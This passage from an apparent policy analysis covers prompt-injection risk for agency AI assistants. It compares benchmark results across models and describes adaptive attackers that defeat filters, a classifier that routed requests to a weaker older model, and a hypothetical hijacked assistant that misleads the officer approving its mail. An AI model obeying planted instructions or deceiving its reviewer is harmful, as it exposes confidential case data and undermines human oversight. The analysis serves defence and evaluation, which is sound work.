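The GPT-5.6 results matter most to agencies because OpenAI's certified service has offered GPT-5.6 models since August. On this test, an attacker's chances were roughly twice as high against Luna as against Sol, and a FedRAMP certification would not show that difference. Agencies therefore have good reason to compare models before choosing one.

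The comparison isn't perfectly fair. Anthropic notes that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, while the Claude models ran without injection-specific safeguards. That would tend to favor the competitors. But Anthropic also chose to publish a benchmark on which its own models do best.

Opus 5's failure rate more than doubled between July and September, although the model had not changed. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks to the test, and in the September tests, Anthropic's other safety systems could also pass some requests to an older model. An agency comparing two providers therefore needs results from the same version of the test.

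The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of task. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer through the screen, where an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1 percent of the time. When it called tools through a program, as the safety agency's assistant does, the rate was 0.0 percent, according to Anthropic. This result is the best evidence for the view that the provider's model can be the main defense against injection.

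Anthropic has released two major models since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included, though Anthropic also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has its own section on injection. An agency considering Fable 5.2 should use those figures instead of the ones for Fable 5.1.

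Newer models don't always resist prompt injection better than older ones. VentureBeat reported in June that attacks on Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with limited availability, succeeded 5.9 percent of the time in a test of web browsing without safeguards. In July, Anthropic reported a 29.7 percent success rate for attacks on its successor, Mythos 5, on what appears to be the same test. An agency that assumed the upgrade was safer would have been wrong, at least with safeguards off.

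OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could fix the weaknesses the attacks revealed before release. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, one type of attack worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 (20.0 against 20.8 percent, where lower is better). Both results can be true, because OpenAI could have blocked one type of attack without making the model much harder to attack in general. But an agency that saw only OpenAI's figure would probably overestimate how much the upgrade improved security.

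### Attackers who practice

Because a benchmark replays old attacks and a real attacker can write new ones, Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to write better injections by trying them on models. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the original version against earlier Claude models on those same scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models. It later built a stronger version, trained longer on more varied attacks.

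The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All three models had extended reasoning turned on. Anthropic runs the filter on incoming text.

| Model | Original attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
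| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 rarely followed planted instructions when tested against the original attacker, but followed them nine times in ten against a stronger one. An attack's success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a provider that reports a low rate should say how strong the attacker was.

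Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, which is fair. The employer's representative can't practice on the safety agency's assistant, doesn't know its standing instructions and would probably be noticed well before the two-hundredth email. But a foreign intelligence service could build a similar assistant from the same model and practice on that.

In the Fable 5.1 tests, one of Anthropic's safety classifiers passed dangerous requests about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. With the stronger attacker, this classifier diverted about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came from a response by the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted requests, which were probably different in kind. But it does show that a safeguard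 against one danger can weaken the defense against another.

The model that processes the mail may not be the one named in the contract, and an agency can't discover this from its side of the API unless the provider tells it which model answered. Only the provider can fix the interaction, so an agency can't take on this duty, however skilled its staff. Anthropic says it is working on a fix.

### An open challenge by email

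Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded, according to Willison (2026). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few written rules telling it never to reveal credentials or send data outside because of something in an email.

The setup is much closer to the safety agency's than a coding test is, and the result is encouraging. But the same model, Opus 4.6, did badly when it operated a computer through the screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards (VentureBeat). In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so an agency can't apply one number for a model to every use.

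Irarrázaval's assistant also had an easier job because it never had a legitimate reason to send its secret to anyone, so a flat ban didn't interfere with its work. The safety agency's assistant sends case documents to outsiders every day, so the model has to distinguish proper requests from improper ones, sometimes when both come from the same person.

### What filters add

A filter can check text coming in or actions going out. Anthropic's incoming filters, which it calls probes, inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In some products, Anthropic adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. It calls this combination auto mode.

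The probes helped a lot in some tests and very little in others. Against the stronger coding attacker, they cut the success rate on Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. On Sonnet 5 they made only a small difference. In a test where the model operated a computer through the screen, two out of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with or without the probes.

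Auto mode did better in a September test of web browsing, with 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, compared with 29 successes without safeguards. Opus 5 had a similar result in July. The Decoder covered that result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also cited OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

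The zero may understate the risk. Even if the 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes is consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 370. More importantly, the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and hadn't practiced on auto mode.

Filters perform much worse against attacks tailored to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Anthropic cites as a warning against fixed tests, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defenses, including several filters. The attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time, though the designers of most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

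Anthropic's injection tables also don't give the false alarm rate. Case officers' mail is full of instructions, such as "please send the inspection report to our new counsel." A filter that stopped one in twenty of these would annoy the officers, and somebody would soon ask the administrator to turn it off. A filter on outgoing actions has a similar problem at this agency, because officers often want to send case documents to outsiders.

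Responsibility is easier to share for a filter than for the model. The provider can update the filter for all its customers, while the agency has to check that the filter is on, that it scans mail as well as what the officer types, and that it doesn't block ordinary work. But the Shade results are a poor basis for treating a filter as a complete fix or for relaxing a repair deadline under FedRAMP's vulnerability rules.

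### How small chances add up

Repeated attempts can make a prompt injection likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 percent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

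| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Zero, because the model has no such tool | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Retraining helps, but may not help enough. Suppose the provider improves its model so that it follows one planted instruction in 2,000 instead of one in 200. Over 1,000 hostile messages, the chance that at least one works falls from above 99 percent to about 39 percent. That would be a welcome improvement for the press office, but the safety agency would still have a serious chance of exposing a witness.

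The measurements don't support the assumption that attempts are independent. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts success rates of 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol show the same pattern, succeeding 3.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 percent within 15, where the formula predicts about 38 percent.

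The likely explanation is that an average covers some situations where attacks work easily and others where they almost never do. Once attacks have succeeded in the easy situations, further attempts add little. If the safety agency's assistant is one of the easy cases, the employer's representative may succeed on the second or third email. The agency has to test its own assistant to find out, because an average from someone else's scenarios won't show this.

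The assumption can also be wrong in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. If twelve agencies use the same model in much the same way, an email that works at one of them will probably work at several.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

The control in the bottom row of the table works even if the model follows every injected instruction. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, it cannot email the witness file, no matter how many messages the employer's representative writes. The model can still write a request for a mail tool, but the agency's program will do nothing with it because the tool doesn't exist.

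The zero holds only if the program enforces it. A standing instruction telling the model not to send attachments is only more text, so it belongs in one of the upper rows. The agency also has to look for other ways data could get out. An assistant without a mail tool might still be able to add an outsider to a calendar invitation or load a web address that contains the data.

Many useful limits fall between full access and none. The program could let the assistant save drafts but not send them, or send text but not attachments. It could also open only the case file the officer is working on, so a successful injection exposes one case instead of all of them. These limits reduce the damage from a successful attack, though not the chance of one. The agency can work out how much damage is possible by reading its own code, but nobody can work that out by inspecting a model.

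### Keeping plans away from untrusted text

Removing tools would stop the assistant from answering the officers' mail, which they wanted it to do. Some researchers have tried to keep the tools while preventing outside text from controlling how the assistant uses them.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other extracts information from untrusted documents but can't call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that data against security rules before each tool call.

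For the safety agency, the steps might be to read each new message, decide whether it asks for more time, and if so send the sender a standard reply. The model that reads the employer's message could be fooled completely and might misreport whether the message asks for more time. But it can't add a step that attaches the witness file, because the other model wrote the steps without seeing the message. If a step did involve an attachment, the software could still refuse to send a restricted file to that recipient.

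On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with a security guarantee, while the same kind of assistant without the defense completed 84 percent. That is a reduction of about one-twelfth. Many agencies would accept it for an assistant that handles mail that could expose a witness, but probably not for one that summarizes the news.

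The loss could be larger in practice. CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps. Our case officer asked the assistant to "answer the routine requests," and the steps for that depend on what the messages say. The agency would have to list the kinds of routine request in advance and leave everything else to the officer. Someone would also have to write and maintain the security rules, and if they contained a mistake, the guarantee would no longer hold.

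CaMeL's guarantee covers the assistant's actions, not the truth of what it writes. An applicant's hidden text could make a recruiting assistant leave a problem out of its summary without the assistant taking any forbidden action. CaMeL would do little to prevent this, so the recruiting office would still depend on the model, a filter or a person who reads the file.

Microsoft's related system, FIDES, uses information flow control, which labels data by how far to trust it and who may see it, and blocks actions that the labels don't allow. According to PYMNTS, it aims to prevent indirect injection deterministically, by fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. This is closer to what NIST's AC-4 control requires than a list of approved connectors is. A provider could offer such a system as part of a certified platform, but only the agency could say which case files are restricted and from whom.

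The division of duties therefore depends on who writes the program around the model. An agency that uses a bare API controls the strongest defense itself. It would be unreasonable to hold an agency that bought a finished assistant responsible for a limit the vendor gave it no way to set.

### Approval by a person

The agency could also have an officer approve each consequential action. This would probably have stopped the employer's message if the officer had seen the outside address and the name of the attachment before the mail went out.

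The program, rather than the model, has to produce what the officer sees. Participants in Gray Swan's contest had to hide their attacks from the user, and they succeeded against every model. A model that follows a planted instruction to send the witness file may also follow one to describe the message as a routine extension. If the program displays the actual recipient and attachment, the model cannot mislead the officer about them.

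If the assistant prepares 40 messages a day and the officer spends 15 seconds reviewing each, approval takes 10 minutes a day, which seems manageable. The greater risk is that the officer stops reading after a month of harmless messages. The agency could require approval only for messages with attachments or new recipients, so that requests are rare enough to get some attention.

The officer works for the agency, so no provider can promise that the officer will do the check. But the provider of a finished assistant can require approval by default and show the officer the right details.

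### Test results that an agency could use

A safety agency comparing four model services would learn a good deal from published system cards, without having to ask any provider for extra evidence under FedRAMP's rules. But the cards measure different things, so the agency couldn't directly compare OpenAI's results with Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat's June report, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, used attacks that OpenAI already knew, and gave a score where higher is better. Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeed, broken down by type of task.

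A system card's summary can also be more favorable than its tables. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked injections less effectively than before. It criticizes Anthropic for disclosing this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and reports comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

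To be useful for an ATO, a provider's results would need to state:

- the exact model version, and any other model that may answer in its place
- whether a filter was on, and whether government customers get the same filter
- whether the model was reading mail, browsing the web, writing code or operating a screen
- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could practice on the same model and defenses
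- the success rate per attempt, and the share of scenarios broken at least once
- how often the filter stopped harmless text

Anthropic already publishes most of this for its commercial products without revealing the wording of its attacks, so secrecy isn't a good reason for other providers to withhold it. The results would be more useful if a provider ran the tests on its certified government service, where features and filters may differ, and repeated them when it changed the model.

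A shared, independent benchmark with new attacks each quarter would give agencies comparable figures and make it harder for providers to train for the test. NIST, whose AI center took part in the contest, calls such competitions "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are."

None of these results would cover the safety agency's own mail tool. A provider, or a company like Gray Swan, could test it by sending attacks to a test copy of the assistant loaded with an invented case. The agency would see which tool requests the model made and which of them the agency's program refused, and the tester wouldn't have to share any working attacks.
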